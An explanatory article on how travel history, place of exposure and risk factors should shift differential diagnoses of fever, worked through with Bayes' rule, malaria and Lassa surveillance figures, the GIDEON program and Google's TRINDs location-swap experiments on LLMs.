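# How location, risk factors and symptoms change the diagnoses of large language models

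## How place, exposure and symptoms enter a diagnosis

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that answers written questions. People ask LLMs about their own symptoms, and doctors ask them about patients. LLMs usually reply with a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the case, ranked roughly by probability. A trip to West Africa, a job on a farm or the name of a town may change the order, even if the symptoms are the same. Details like these, which are neither symptoms nor test results, are called contextual cues.

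Some of these changes in diagnosis are correct, because diseases differ between regions, but others are mistakes. One easy mistake is to assume that patients were infected where they are now. Telling correct changes from mistakes takes some knowledge of how doctors use location in diagnosis.

### A fever with and without its history

On 21 September 2024, a 32-year-old Cameroonian woman went to the emergency department of her local hospital in the UK after two days of fever, vomiting and body aches. A doctor diagnosed a viral infection and sent her home. The hospital's records contain no travel history. Two days later, feeling worse, she went to a neighbouring hospital, where someone asked whether she had been abroad. She had returned on 16 September from visiting her family in Cameroon, and she had not been taking tablets to prevent malaria. She had *Plasmodium falciparum* malaria, the most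 dangerous kind, and recovered without complications (Petridou and Belfield, 2025, *Impact of climate change and infectious diseases*).

The first doctor's answer was reasonable given the facts available. Fever and aching muscles fit influenza, COVID-19, dengue, malaria, early HIV infection and many other illnesses, and do little to distinguish between them. The doctor therefore relies on the base rate, which is how common each disease is in a group of people before anyone considers the individual's symptoms. Among people in a British town in September, an ordinary virus is far more common than malaria. Among people just back from sub-Saharan Africa with a fever and no other obvious clue, malaria is the most common cause, according to Huits, Hamer and Libman in *Post-Travel Evaluation of the Ill Traveler*, a chapter of the 2026 handbook on travel medicine from the US Centers for Disease Control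 and Prevention (CDC). The woman's symptoms were much the same at both visits, but the second doctor compared her with a different group. Probability theory gives the exact amount by which this changes the probability of each disease.

A risk factor is a fact about the patient that makes a disease more likely. The trip and the missing tablets were both risk factors. Other facts make a disease less likely. Huits and colleagues point out that a documented vaccination against hepatitis A or yellow fever makes that disease a very unlikely cause of jaundice. Taking malaria tablets exactly as prescribed is weaker evidence, because it lowers the risk a good deal but a doctor still has to test for malaria.

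Some diseases kill quickly, so triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where) depends on more than how likely each disease is. If a person has an unexplained fever and has visited a malarial country within the past year, Huits and colleagues want malaria results ideally within a few hours, even if another disease seems more likely. If a patient might have Lassa fever, a viral disease that can spread in hospitals, doctors also have to decide whether to isolate them.

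*Fever in the Returning Traveler* (Van Dessel, Vanbrabant and colleagues, 2026), an overview for emergency doctors, attributes most fevers after travel to common infections such as influenza and COVID-19. In the CDC chapter, malaria, dengue and typhoid-type fevers make up nearly three quarters of the causes identified in several case series, but that figure covers a narrower group of patients. It includes only fevers without a localising sign, which excludes a traveller whose cough points to pneumonia. It also counts only diagnosed cases, and at least a quarter of feverish returning travellers never get a diagnosis.

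### Taking a travel history

A travel history records where the patient has been, when, and what they did there. Patients often leave it out, sometimes because they do not realise it matters, so Petridou and Belfield insist that the doctor must ask. They want place names rather than just "Africa", whether the area was rural or urban, and any stopovers.

After the itinerary, the doctor asks about exposures. Swimming in a lake raises the possibility of schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, or leptospirosis, a bacterial infection. Unpasteurised milk suggests brucellosis, and a tick bite suggests other infections. The doctor also asks about animals, sexual contacts, sick companions and medical treatment abroad, which can leave a patient carrying drug-resistant bacteria. Accommodation matters too, because an air-conditioned hotel and a relative's house in a village carry different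 risks.

The reason for travel is a clue to a traveller's exposure. People who visit friends and relatives tend to stay longer, go to more remote places and get less advice beforehand, and Huits and colleagues put them at higher risk of malaria, typhoid and tuberculosis. In 2023, TravelHealthPro's *UK malaria cases in returned travellers and updated guidelines* attributed 74% of cases to visits to friends and relatives, 20% to holidays and 6% to business or professional travel. These figures are shares of cases, so they do not show the risk per trip.

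The questions matter outside the tropics as well. Petridou and Belfield describe a 42-year-old man who arrived at a British hospital with a high fever, a sore throat and a widespread rash, two days after returning from a family visit to Bucharest. He spoke little English, and the staff did not at first take a thorough travel or vaccination history. They also did not mention the rash when they called the infection specialists. They treated him for pneumonia, and four days passed before anyone considered measles, against which he had never been vaccinated. By then, staff and patients on several wards had been exposed.

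### Residence, current location and place of exposure

"Where is the patient from?" can refer to at least three places: the patient's residence, the current location of the patient or the patient's device, and the place of exposure, where the patient could have caught the disease. These are the same for someone who never travels.

A tourist's home, current location and place of exposure can all differ. For example, a woman who lives in Manchester might be bitten by an infected mosquito during a week in Thailand, then develop dengue after flying on to Sydney.

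The woman with malaria was a migrant visiting relatives. Her residence and current location were both in the UK, which was misleading because she was exposed in Cameroon. Her nationality would have been a poor substitute for asking where she had travelled, since a British colleague who went on the same trip would have had the same exposure, while a Cameroonian who had not left Britain for ten years would not.

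An expatriate's home country can mislead a doctor. Suppose an engineer from Houston has worked in southern Nigeria for two years and falls ill in the first week of home leave. The engineer is currently in Houston and may well have a Houston address on the insurance card, but lives in Nigeria and was exposed there. A doctor who asks about "recent trips" could easily hear about the flight to Texas and not about the two years in Nigeria.

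### Why the dates matter

The incubation period is the time between infection and first symptoms. A doctor can count back from the first symptoms to estimate when, and sometimes where, a patient would have caught each disease on the list. The woman fell ill around 19 September. Falciparum malaria usually takes 6 to 30 days to appear, so she most likely caught it between 20 August and 13 September, before she flew home. Influenza takes one to three days, so if she had had influenza, she would have caught it between 16 and 18 September, on the journey or back in Britain.

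Huits and colleagues ask doctors to establish three intervals: from return to first symptoms, from each exposure to first symptoms, and from first symptoms to the consultation. These intervals can rule out some diseases. Dengue symptoms appear within 14 days of exposure. Viral haemorrhagic fevers, which include Lassa and Ebola, rarely take more than 21 days to appear, so a fever that starts a month after the patient left the affected region almost certainly has another cause.

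The dates can also make an obvious diagnosis implausible. Van Dessel and colleagues give the example of a traveller who spends one night in a malarial region and has a fever the next day. Malaria is biologically implausible because the falciparum parasite typically needs more than a week to cause symptoms. In this case malaria is a lure diagnosis, a disease that sounds plausible because a single contextual cue brings it to mind, although other diseases are more probable.

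Other infections appear long after a trip. *Plasmodium vivax*, another malaria parasite, can lie dormant in the liver, and about half of the cases in travellers start more than 30 days after the trip. The CDC chapter therefore advises doctors to consider malaria in anyone who has been to a malarial area in the past year. Visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease spread by sandflies, usually takes two to ten months to appear and can take years, as can tuberculosis. A question about travel in "the last few weeks" would miss some of these patients.

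### A country is often too large a unit

Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that ticks carry, is much more common in some parts of the United States than in others. CDC's *Nationally Notifiable Infectious Diseases and Conditions, United States* lists 16,675 cases for New York State in 2022, including New York City, and none for Oklahoma. The CDC tables for 2023 list 22,173 cases for New York and 3 for Oklahoma. New York has about five times as many people, which explains very little of the difference.

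The figures have two weaknesses. States with many cases classify them under different rules from states with few, so the exact ratio means little. The counts also reflect where people live, not where they were infected, according to CDC's *Lyme Disease Surveillance and Data*. A Manhattan resident infected by a tick upstate is counted as a New York City case. Neither problem comes close to explaining the gap between 3 cases and 22,000.

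Lassa fever is similarly uneven across Nigeria. People catch it mainly from food or household objects contaminated by infected rats. Petridou and Belfield report 3 suspected cases in Zamfara state and 2,613 in Ondo state in 2024. Suspected cases are loosely defined. The *Lassa Fever Situation Report* (2025) from the Nigeria Centre for Disease Control and Prevention (NCDC) includes anyone who has at least one ordinary symptom, such as fever or muscle pain, and has had contact with rodent urine or droppings or with a known or probable case. It also includes anyone with unexplained bleeding. Laboratories confirmed 1,148 of the 9,389 suspected cases in 2025.

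The confirmed cases cluster just as strongly. Four of Nigeria's 36 states (Ondo, Bauchi, Edo and Taraba) had 89% of them in 2025. For 2026, up to 15 November, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports 87% in five states, including 37% in Ondo. Some of this clustering may reflect where doctors look for the disease and where laboratories can test for it. Still, "recently in Nigeria" covers people whose chances of exposure to the virus differ widely. Knowing that a patient spent a night in a house with rats in the food store may be more informative than knowing which state they were in.

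Malaria risk also varies within South Africa, where the disease is present in parts of Limpopo, Mpumalanga and KwaZulu-Natal but absent from Cape Town. Asking a Cape Town resident only about travel abroad would not reveal a weekend spent in the malarial part of Limpopo.

### How good the evidence for asking is

*Recommendations for Updating Fever and Inflammation of Unknown Origin* (Wright, Stelmash and colleagues, 2024) reports that no study has evaluated the predictive value of taking a travel history, or what happens to patients afterwards. The researchers surveyed a panel of experts on unexplained fever through several rounds of anonymous questionnaires, a method for reaching agreement where data are thin. Of the 50 experts they invited, 26 agreed to take part and 23, from 11 countries, completed the first round. The panel still recommended that doctors consider residence, how common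 diseases are locally and travel history. Agreement on residence and travel history was strong, passing all three of the panel's statistical thresholds.

The panel dealt with fevers that last three weeks or more and remain unexplained after a first round of tests, which is a different problem from a fever five days after a flight. The remark about missing studies is a comment in the discussion, not the result of a systematic search, and none of the panellists came from Africa or Latin America. The panel's evidence on geography comes from pooled studies, in which patients in Southeast Asia were more likely than patients in Europe to have a fever caused by infection rather than by a non-infectious inflammatory disease.

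Biology, surveillance figures and stories like the woman's give doctors strong reasons to ask about travel. They are weaker evidence of how many missed diagnoses the question prevents, or of exactly how far a given answer should move a given disease up the list.

### What an LLM has to go on

A doctor who forgets to ask about travel may still notice a sunburn or an airline tag on a bag. An LLM that receives a written case has only its prompt, the text it gets before it answers. Its training may include a great deal about where malaria occurs, but it has no information about where this patient has been unless the prompt contains it. Besides the patient's own words, the prompt may include text added by the software around the model, such as instructions, today's date, notes from earlier conversations, a medical record or, with some software, a location. Suppose the woman had typed that she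 had a fever and aching muscles, and the software had added the name of her town, perhaps without her knowing. The only place named in the prompt would then have been her town, not Cameroon, where she caught malaria.

Researchers can study this dependence on the prompt by writing a vignette, a short patient case like those in medical exams, and editing it. In a deletion experiment, they remove one kind of information, such as the travel history, and measure how the model's answers change. In a location swap, they change only the place.

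## What probability theory says location should change

To judge how an LLM's answers change in such experiments, we need to know how much they should change. We can work this out with Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate of a disease with how well the disease explains the symptoms.

### Bayes' rule

Let D stand for a disease and S for the patient's symptoms. P(D) is the base rate. P(S | D), read as "the probability of S given D", is the share of people with the disease who have these symptoms. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability a doctor wants, that of the disease given the symptoms:

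P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) / P(S)

P(S) is the share of the whole group who have these symptoms for any reason. A disease is therefore probable if it is common in the group and often causes these symptoms, and if little else in the group causes them.

The arithmetic is easier with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. To update the odds, a doctor multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a finding occurs in people with the disease as in people without it.

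*Imported diseases in travellers presenting to the emergency department* (Desmet, Henckaerts and colleagues, 2023) measured some of these ratios in 253 ill travellers tested for malaria at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Headache was present in 75% of the malaria patients and 56% of the others, a ratio of only 1.3. A low platelet count was much more informative, as it was present in 78% of the malaria patients and 13% of the others, a ratio of 6.

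Suppose a traveller has a 20% chance of malaria. A headache would raise it to 25%, and a low platelet count on its own would raise it to 60%. For a patient who starts at 0.1%, the same platelet count raises the chance only to about 0.6%. This last figure is rough because the likelihood ratio comes from travellers. Even a good blood marker therefore can't correct an estimate that starts from the wrong group's probability.

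### When the place of exposure is unknown

Often the doctor or the LLM knows where the patient lives but not where the patient has been. Let R stand for residence and e for one possible travel history, such as "no travel" or "two weeks in rural Cameroon". Exactly one of these histories is true, so the probability of the disease is the sum of its probabilities under each history, weighted by how likely that history is:

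P(D | S, R) = Σ P(D | S, e, R) × P(e | S, R)

The sign Σ means "add up over every possible e". The formula so far is exact, but it becomes more useful with one assumption: once we know every place the patient visited within the incubation period, and what they did there, residence adds almost nothing about which infection it is. A mosquito in Cameroon is no more likely to infect a visitor from Manchester than one from Lyon. R then drops out of the first factor:

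P(D | S, R) = Σ P(D | S, e) × P(e | S, R)

Residence still matters in the second factor, because it helps predict where the patient has been. Most people have probably stayed near home, so a New York address should raise the probability of Lyme disease. Current location is also a clue to exposure, but it can be a very poor one. *Epidemiological and clinical characteristics of imported malaria patients* describes 120 people admitted to a hospital in Shandong, China, between January 2021 and June 2026. According to their travel histories, 115 were exposed in Africa and the other five elsewhere abroad.

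Malaria risk that seems to depend on the type of traveller can really depend on where they went. In *High prevalence of malaria in a non-endemic setting among febrile episodes*, Garcia-Ruiz de Morales, Morcate and colleagues (2021) reviewed 328 patients with suspected malaria at a hospital near Madrid. Of the people living in Spain who had visited friends and relatives abroad, 39% had malaria, compared with 8% of other travellers. However, 169 of the 176 people in the first group had been in sub-Saharan Africa, but only 7 of the 25 other travellers had.

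Immunity is the main exception to this assumption. People who have had malaria many times can carry a few parasites without being ill. In 16 of the Madrid patients, only a sensitive genetic test (PCR) found the parasite. Ten of those 16 came in with a fever, and five of the ten had another clear explanation for it, such as influenza. So for someone who grew up with malaria, a positive test is weaker evidence that malaria is causing their current fever. Slow diseases such as tuberculosis are less of a problem, because a childhood home still counts as a place visited within the incubation period.

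The formula gives a standard for judging experiments on LLMs. If a vignette contains a full travel history, moving the patient's home from Manchester to Lyon should leave the differential diagnosis almost unchanged, while moving the trip from Cameroon to Thailand should change it a lot. If the vignette has no travel history, moving the home should change the differential only as much as residents' likely exposures differ between the two places. If an experimenter deletes the travel history, the probability of malaria should fall to the average for patients whose travel is unknown, which is low but not zero.

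### A fever in San Francisco

An illustrative example shows how low that average can be. Suppose that 0.5% of the feverish adults at a San Francisco clinic have just returned from a malarial region, and that 20% of those have malaria. Among 1,000 feverish adults, five are recent travellers and one has malaria. For a patient whose travel is unknown, the formula gives:

0.005 × 20% + 0.995 × (almost 0%) ≈ 0.1%

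If the patient then mentions a recent trip to a malarial region, the probability rises 200-fold, to 20%. If the patient has not travelled, it falls to nearly zero, but not exactly zero, because malaria occasionally spreads without travel. For example, Garcia-Ruiz de Morales and colleagues excluded one patient who had caught it in a hospital.

Suppose a program treats "unknown" as "no travel". It drops the first term, which contributed practically all of the 0.1%. It then assigns all 1,000 patients a malaria risk of about zero, including the one who has malaria.

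This mistake is hard to see in overall accuracy. A program that never diagnoses malaria is right about malaria for 999 of the 1,000 patients. It would lose little accuracy on a test made up of typical clinic patients, so researchers have to include enough travellers or edit the cases.

The opposite mistake is to treat "unknown" as "has travelled". The program would then predict 200 malaria cases among the 1,000 patients instead of one.

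### Malaria among real travellers

The 0.5% is invented, but the 20% is close to real averages. *Aetiology of fever in returning travellers and migrants* (Buss, Genton and D'Acremont, 2020) pooled 30 studies and found malaria in 22% of fevers. *Fever in returned travelers* (2007) reports malaria in 21% of 6,957 feverish patients at clinics in GeoSentinel, an international network of travel and tropical medicine clinics.

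Malaria's share of fevers varies by destination, so an average of about 20% is a poor guide to any particular trip. *Etiology and outcome of fever after a stay in the tropics* (2006), a study of 1,842 fevers at a referral centre, found malaria in 35% of fevers after a stay in Africa, 9% after Asia and 4% after Latin America. Dengue was more common than malaria after a stay in Asia or Latin America.

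"Africa" is also too broad. Mendelson, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Regional Variation in Travel-related Illness acquired in Africa, March 1997–May 2011*, divided GeoSentinel patients by the part of the continent they had visited:

| Region visited | Travellers with feverish illness | Malaria cases | Share with malaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Africa | 2,607 | 1,809 | 69.4% |
| Central Africa | 626 | 416 | 66.5% |
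| Eastern Africa | 1,474 | 515 | 34.9% |
| Northern Africa | 219 | 37 | 16.9% |
| Southern Africa | 579 | 12 | 2.1% |

African tick bite fever, a bacterial infection, was the leading cause of fever after a trip to southern Africa, with 47% of cases. An LLM that answers "malaria" to any fever after "a trip to Africa" would usually be right if the traveler had been to Ghana, but nearly always wrong if they had been to Botswana.

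These percentages are probably higher than in an ordinary clinic, because specialist centres see patients whom other doctors already suspect of having a tropical disease. In the Leuven emergency department, 38 of the 173 patients back from sub-Saharan Africa (22%) had malaria, compared with 1 of 49 from Southeast Asia and none of 16 from Latin America. Even this study included only patients a doctor had chosen to test for malaria.

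The figures are also old. According to *Travel-associated Illness Trends and Clusters, 2000–2010*, malaria's share of all illness among GeoSentinel patients fell over that decade, including among those returning from sub-Saharan Africa. For *Causes of fever in returning travelers* (2022), Camprubí-Ferrer, Cobuccio and colleagues enrolled 765 feverish travellers in Europe between 2017 and 2019. Of the 455 whose fever had no obvious source, 96 had malaria and 92 had dengue.

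The share of feverish travellers who have malaria is also much higher than the risk per trip. *Arthropod-borne diseases among travellers arriving in Europe from Africa, 2015 to 2019* reports 426 malaria cases per 100,000 travellers from Cameroon, or about 0.4%. That is the probability of malaria given the trip alone. The 66.5% for Central Africa is the share among travellers who had a fever and went to a specialist clinic. A model that quoted the 0.4% to a feverish patient back from Cameroon would be leaving out the effect of the fever.

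### The most probable disease and the one to test for

The disease a doctor must test for can differ from the one the patient most probably has. At the referral centre, 24% of the fevers were never diagnosed, and all of those patients did well. Falciparum malaria caused five of the nine deaths. Patients usually come to little harm if a doctor fails to identify a passing virus, but they can die if the doctor misses malaria.

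A Japanese study gives an example of the two answers. *Identification of pathogens causing fever in returning travelers using next-generation sequencing* (Gotoh, Hamada and colleagues, 2025) examined stored samples from seven travellers whose fevers had remained unexplained. All seven carried a coronavirus that usually causes colds. The researchers suggest treating such fevers as colds, but only after ruling out diseases such as malaria and dengue. Seven patients is very few, and finding a virus does not prove that it caused the fever, but the advice to rule out malaria and dengue first does not depend on that result.

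A simple calculation shows when a test is worthwhile. Let p be the probability of malaria, c the cost of a test (including the wait and any false alarm) and L the extra harm from missing a case instead of finding it promptly. Without a test, the average loss per patient is p × L. With a perfect test, it is c. Testing is therefore better when:

p > c / L

If missing a case is 500 times as bad as doing a test, the threshold for testing is 0.2%. A feverish traveller with a 20% chance of malaria is at 100 times the threshold, and even the 2% found after trips to southern Africa is ten times the threshold. The ratio of 500 is illustrative, but a high ratio is plausible. Garcia-Ruiz de Morales and colleagues describe the standard blood tests as cheap and delay as the main cause of severe illness and death. Even among diagnosed malaria patients in the United States, about 10% become severely ill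 and 0.3% die, according to Huits and colleagues.

Desmet and colleagues describe a missed case of malaria in a man who saw his general practitioner after five days of shivering and weakness. The doctor prescribed paracetamol and did not order a blood test for malaria. Four days later the man arrived at the emergency department with a fever and altered consciousness, and he needed intensive care for severe falciparum malaria. Five of the 40 malaria patients in the study had earlier seen a doctor who did not consider malaria.

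The San Francisco patient whose travel is unknown has a 0.1% chance of malaria, which is below the 0.2% threshold. Testing all 1,000 such patients would find one case, but the harm this prevents is only worth 500 tests. If the clinic instead asks everyone about travel and tests the five who say yes, it finds the same case with five tests. Asking is worthwhile as long as one question is less than about half as burdensome as a blood test. So the right response to an unexplained fever with unknown travel history is usually to ask where the patient has been before testing for malaria or dismissing it, which an LLM can also do in a conversation.

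### Current guidance on fever after travel

The 2026 CDC handbook's rule to test every feverish traveller returning from a malarial area makes sense if the threshold for testing is very low, though the handbook gives no number. The patient need not have a fever during the visit, since malaria patients sometimes have a normal temperature then and report only earlier fever or chills. Diarrhoea or a cough should not reassure the doctor either, and Huits and colleagues warn against mistaking malaria for gastroenteritis.

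One negative test is not enough to rule out malaria. If no other diagnosis emerges, the handbook advises repeating the standard tests two or three times over the first 24 to 48 hours, because early infections may involve too few parasites to detect. In the Madrid study, the thick smear, a common way of examining blood under a microscope, detected 83% of infections and gave no false positives. By Bayes' rule, if a traveller starts with a 20% chance of malaria, a negative smear lowers it to about 4%, still well above the illustrative threshold of 0.2%. If the errors were independent, a second negative result would lower it to 0.7% and a third to 0.1%. The errors are probably not independent, because a patient with very few parasites may test negative each time.

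Huits and colleagues advise doctors to treat for malaria without a positive test only in rare circumstances. They also recommend blood cultures, which can detect typhoid, and offering every feverish patient an HIV test.

A detailed itinerary can sometimes lower the probability of malaria enough to matter. Van Dessel and colleagues cite Suriname, where most cities are essentially free of malaria and the risk is concentrated in remote border areas. They consider malaria exceedingly unlikely in a traveller who stayed away from those areas. A model given only the country name cannot tell whether the traveller did, so it should ask where they went or recommend the test.

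*The use of artificial intelligence in assessing fever in the returning traveller* (Gandhi, Morjaria and colleagues, 2026) describes MALrisk, a program meant to reduce testing by using six facts about a feverish traveller to decide whether to suspect malaria. In its test set, MALrisk flagged every malaria case and 28% of the other patients, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases it catches runs from 96% to 100%. At the lower end of that range, if 20 out of 100 travellers had malaria, it would save about 58 tests and miss 0.8 cases on average. If missing one case is as bad as doing 500 extra tests, those misses are as bad as 400 extra tests, so testing everyone is safer unless the program catches almost every case.

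### GIDEON, a program that asks for the place of exposure

Doctors had software that used Bayes' rule in this way long before LLMs. *GIDEON* (Berger, 2005) describes a commercial program that grew out of a project begun in 1990 and by 2005 covered 338 infectious diseases in 220 countries. The doctor enters the symptoms and test results and, separately, the incubation period, the type of exposure and the country where the patient caught the disease.

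GIDEON stores how common each disease is in each country and how often each disease causes each symptom. It multiplies the two for every disease compatible with the case, then compares the results to produce a ranked list with probabilities. In Berger's example, a patient has fever and joint pain after a trip to Indonesia. The program ranks chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease, first. Mycoplasma, a bacterial infection, comes second, partly because the user has not entered that the patient has no cough.

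Berger then keeps the symptoms but replaces Indonesia with a simulated bioterrorist attack, which amounts to a location swap. Ebola moves to the top of the list, at 42.9%. The new answer is also correct, given the new assumption about exposure.

GIDEON calculates the first factor in the exposure formula, the probability of each disease given the symptoms and the place of exposure. It leaves the second factor, where the patient is likely to have been, to the doctor. A doctor who does not know can choose "Worldwide", but this option includes diseases from everywhere and does not estimate where this patient may have gone. An LLM that gets a free-text message has to handle both factors, and no form requires anyone to enter the country.

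Berger acknowledges several weaknesses in GIDEON. It treats each country as a single unit, so it lists malaria for a fever in Venezuela even if the patient lives outside the southern region where the disease occurs. Some of the disease figures are educated guesses. Togo has published so little that GIDEON relies on publications from neighbouring Ghana.

National figures may also suit residents better than visitors. *Fever in the tropics*, a study of hospital patients in South India, points out that travellers and residents have different causes of fever because their exposures and immunity differ. If GIDEON applies a country's general disease rates to a tourist who spent a week there, it may overestimate the chance of diseases that mostly affect residents.

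Its accuracy has varied a lot between tests. In a blinded study of 500 cases by Berger, who is a salaried adviser to the company that sells the program, the correct diagnosis was on the list 94.7% of the time and first 75% of the time. A separate study of hospital patients in Boston found the correct diagnosis on the list in 69% of cases and first in 60%.

Gandhi and colleagues report a 2008 test of GIDEON on travellers with fever. Among those with a confirmed or probable infection, GIDEON put the correct diagnosis in its top five 64% of the time. That figure was over 80% for malaria as a whole, dengue and rickettsial infections (the group that includes African tick bite fever). But GIDEON missed 31 diagnoses altogether, 11 of them severe or life-threatening diseases, including falciparum malaria. Accuracy also fell when users entered more than three clinical findings.

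## Experiments on tropical diseases: removing details and moving the patient

GIDEON has a separate field for the country where the patient caught the disease. An LLM gets the location only if the text of the case mentions it, so researchers have to edit that text to measure how much the location matters. Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues at Google (2024) did this in *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, using a set of vignettes called TRINDs. They removed details from the cases and, separately, changed every patient's location to San Francisco.

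### Five kinds of detail

Pfohl and colleagues (2024) had written the original cases in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* to test LLMs on diseases that matter mostly outside the United States. For each disease, they collected symptoms it shares with many others, symptoms more specific to it, places where it is common, and risk factors such as sleeping without a mosquito net. They then invented a patient who fit these details.

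Asiedu and colleagues took 52 of these cases, covering 50 diseases, and sorted the details into general symptoms, specific symptoms, location, risk factors and personal attributes (age and gender). One case describes a 28-year-old man with sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that tsetse flies spread in parts of sub-Saharan Africa. His general symptoms are fever, severe headaches, irritability, fatigue and aches. His specific symptoms are a rash, confusion and unusual sleepiness during the day. His location is Uige, the province of northern Angola where he lives, and the case does not mention any travel. His risk factor is owning domestic animals.

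The researchers then made nine shorter versions of each case by leaving out some of the details and recombining the rest. They tested the full cases on two Google models, the general-purpose Gemini Ultra and MedLM Medium, which is specialised for medicine. They asked each model for the single most likely diagnosis and repeated every question five times. Another LLM marked the answers, accepting different names for the same disease, such as "tapeworm" for taeniasis, and the researchers checked some of its marks by hand.

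### Accuracy with and without each detail

On the full cases, Gemini Ultra was right 61.5% of the time and MedLM 47.9%. Asiedu and colleagues contrast these results with scores of about 90% on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The comparison is a little unfair because tests built on that exam are usually multiple choice, while the TRINDs prompt offered no options.

They tested the shorter versions on Gemini Ultra:

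| Details in the case | The Uige patient | Accuracy over all cases |
|---|---|---|
| All five kinds | Man of 28 in Uige with domestic animals and all his symptoms | 61.5% |
| Symptoms only | Fever, headaches, aches, rash, confusion, sleepiness | 46.8% |
| Symptoms, age and gender | The same symptoms in a man of 28 | 44.9% |
| Everything except specific symptoms | Man of 28 in Uige with domestic animals, fever, headaches and aches | 44.5% |

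Gemini Ultra did best with symptoms, location and risk factors, slightly better than with the full case, so age and gender added nothing. The researchers suggest that users could leave them out to protect their privacy. *TRINDs* (Tomašev, Ghate and colleagues, 2024), a shorter summary of the project, lists demographics among the information that helps, but the detailed results do not support this for age and gender.

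Each of the 52 cases is worth about two percentage points, so the three lowest scores are practically the same. But *Benchmarking LLMs for global health* (Asiedu, 2025), Google's later account of the project, reports a statistically significant gap between each of them and the score for the full case.

In the last row of the table, a place and a risk factor did not make up for missing specific symptoms, but the marking makes this result hard to interpret. A man in northern Angola with a fever, a headache and aching muscles most probably has malaria, which is far more common there than sleeping sickness. An LLM that answered "malaria" would be reasoning well, but it would be marked wrong because the correct answer was still sleeping sickness, even though the experimenter had deleted the symptoms that point to it. The 44.5% therefore reflects both the model's mistakes and cases that no longer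 contain enough information to identify the disease.

Smallpox, one of the diseases in the set, is an extreme example. An expert who reviewed the cases pointed out that it was eradicated decades ago. No location makes it a likely diagnosis today, and a doctor who saw a similar rash would think of mpox first.

Accuracy also differed a lot between diseases. The models did well on trachoma, HIV and rabies, which are either widespread or distinctive, and badly on tuberculosis. They mostly mistook hepatitis E for hepatitis A, a common mistake among the experts too. Asiedu adds that tapeworm infection was especially easy to miss from symptoms alone.

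### Race, gender and language

The researchers also varied the patient's race (Asian, Black or White) and gender (male, female or non-binary) in separate versions of each full case. Neither change made a statistically significant difference to Gemini's accuracy. This is roughly what we would expect from correct probabilistic reasoning, because race adds very little information once we know where the patient lives. Still, 52 cases are too few to rule out an effect of a few points, or a larger effect on one disease.

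Translating the cases into French had a larger effect. A French-speaking researcher translated them by hand, and Gemini's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 46.0%, about as much as it fell when the English cases included only the symptoms. MedLM also scored 46.0% in French, but its accuracy fell less because it had been lower in English. The place and the symptoms were the same in both languages, so the diagnosis should not have changed.

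Rewriting the original cases in the first person, as a patient might type them, raised Gemini's score to 68.7%. The difference disappeared in a repeat comparison on thousands of additional cases.

### The comparison with seven experts

Seven doctors and public health researchers, living in Kenya, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Switzerland and the United States, answered the same 52 questions with all the details included. They could not look anything up. Asiedu and colleagues kept only the five best scorers, which favours the humans, and combined their answers in several ways.

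Gemini scored significantly higher than the five experts did in total, and higher than their majority answer. The experts did better only on a generous measure that counted a question as correct if any of the five got it right. On a separate set of 153 multiple-choice questions, the majority of experts did about as well as Gemini.

These experts tend to specialise, and a specialist in parasites may not have thought about avian influenza for years. Most of the experts correctly diagnosed avian influenza, which Gemini had trouble with. Most missed giardiasis and river blindness, which Gemini recognised. In practice, they could also have looked up the disease, ordered a test or asked the patient a question. Most ranked symptoms as the most helpful detail, followed by risk factors, location and demographics.

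### Moving the patients to San Francisco

For the location swap, the researchers took every version that included a location and changed it to San Francisco, where they considered the diseases less likely. For example, the man from Uige now lived in San Francisco but still owned domestic animals and slept during the day, and the correct answer was still sleeping sickness.

Gemini's accuracy fell in every version. It fell least when the case included location, symptoms and risk factors, with or without age and gender. It fell most when the case included only location and symptoms, or when either the general or the specific symptoms were missing. The paper's text does not give the size of the drop. Accuracy fell less for some diseases than for others, and Asiedu names rabies as one of the less affected.

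Asiedu and colleagues therefore warn about LLMs that detect the user's location automatically and diagnose from it without considering that the user may have visited a place where the disease is common. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment tests it only in part.

### Why a lower score may be good reasoning

Suppose the odds of sleeping sickness are 2 to 1 among people in Uige with this man's symptoms, and the disease is 10,000 times rarer among residents of San Francisco. If the symptoms are equally good evidence in both places, the odds in San Francisco are 2 to 10,000, or about 0.02%. These figures are invented, but the real ones would have to be very different to make sleeping sickness the best single answer for a Californian who mentions no travel. Encephalitis or meningitis would be a better guess, but either would be marked wrong.

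An LLM whose diagnoses did not depend on location would show no fall in accuracy, so this test would make it look robust even if it diagnosed sleeping sickness in every Californian with drowsiness, a fever and a rash.

Part of the fall in accuracy may still be error. HIV is not rare in San Francisco, and people catch tuberculosis and giardiasis there too, so an LLM that stopped recognising these diseases after the move would be giving too much weight to location. Accuracy on rabies should also change little if its symptoms are so distinctive that few other diseases explain them anywhere. A careful model would therefore lose accuracy mainly on diseases that are confined to certain regions and resemble something more common. An average over 50 diseases cannot show whether Gemini followed this pattern.

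Moving the patient also changes what some risk factors mean. A farmer in Uige who owns domestic animals may spend his days near tsetse flies, but a man in San Francisco who owns them probably has a pet. Sleeping without a mosquito net is a risk in a malarial village but normal in California. Other risk factors, such as contact with a sick relative, are informative anywhere. This may be why risk factors reduced the fall without preventing it.

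The experts did not answer the San Francisco versions. If they had, their scores would probably have fallen too, and the difference between their drop and Gemini's would have measured the model's mistakes better.

The instruction to give only one diagnosis also prevented TRINDs from measuring other useful responses. An LLM might otherwise have listed sleeping sickness third, or asked whether the man had been to Africa, which is the best response when his travel history is unknown.

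### The traveller missing from the experiment

The warning is about someone who is in San Francisco now but was infected elsewhere. To test it, the researchers would have needed to keep the San Francisco address and add a trip. The swap has no such version:

| Residence | Travel in the case | Reasonable view of sleeping sickness | Tested in the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uige | Not mentioned | A leading diagnosis | Yes |
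| San Francisco | Not mentioned | Very unlikely, but ask about travel | Yes, with sleeping sickness as the correct answer |
| San Francisco | Several months in rural Uige | High on the list | No |
| San Francisco | Has never left California | Practically ruled out | No |

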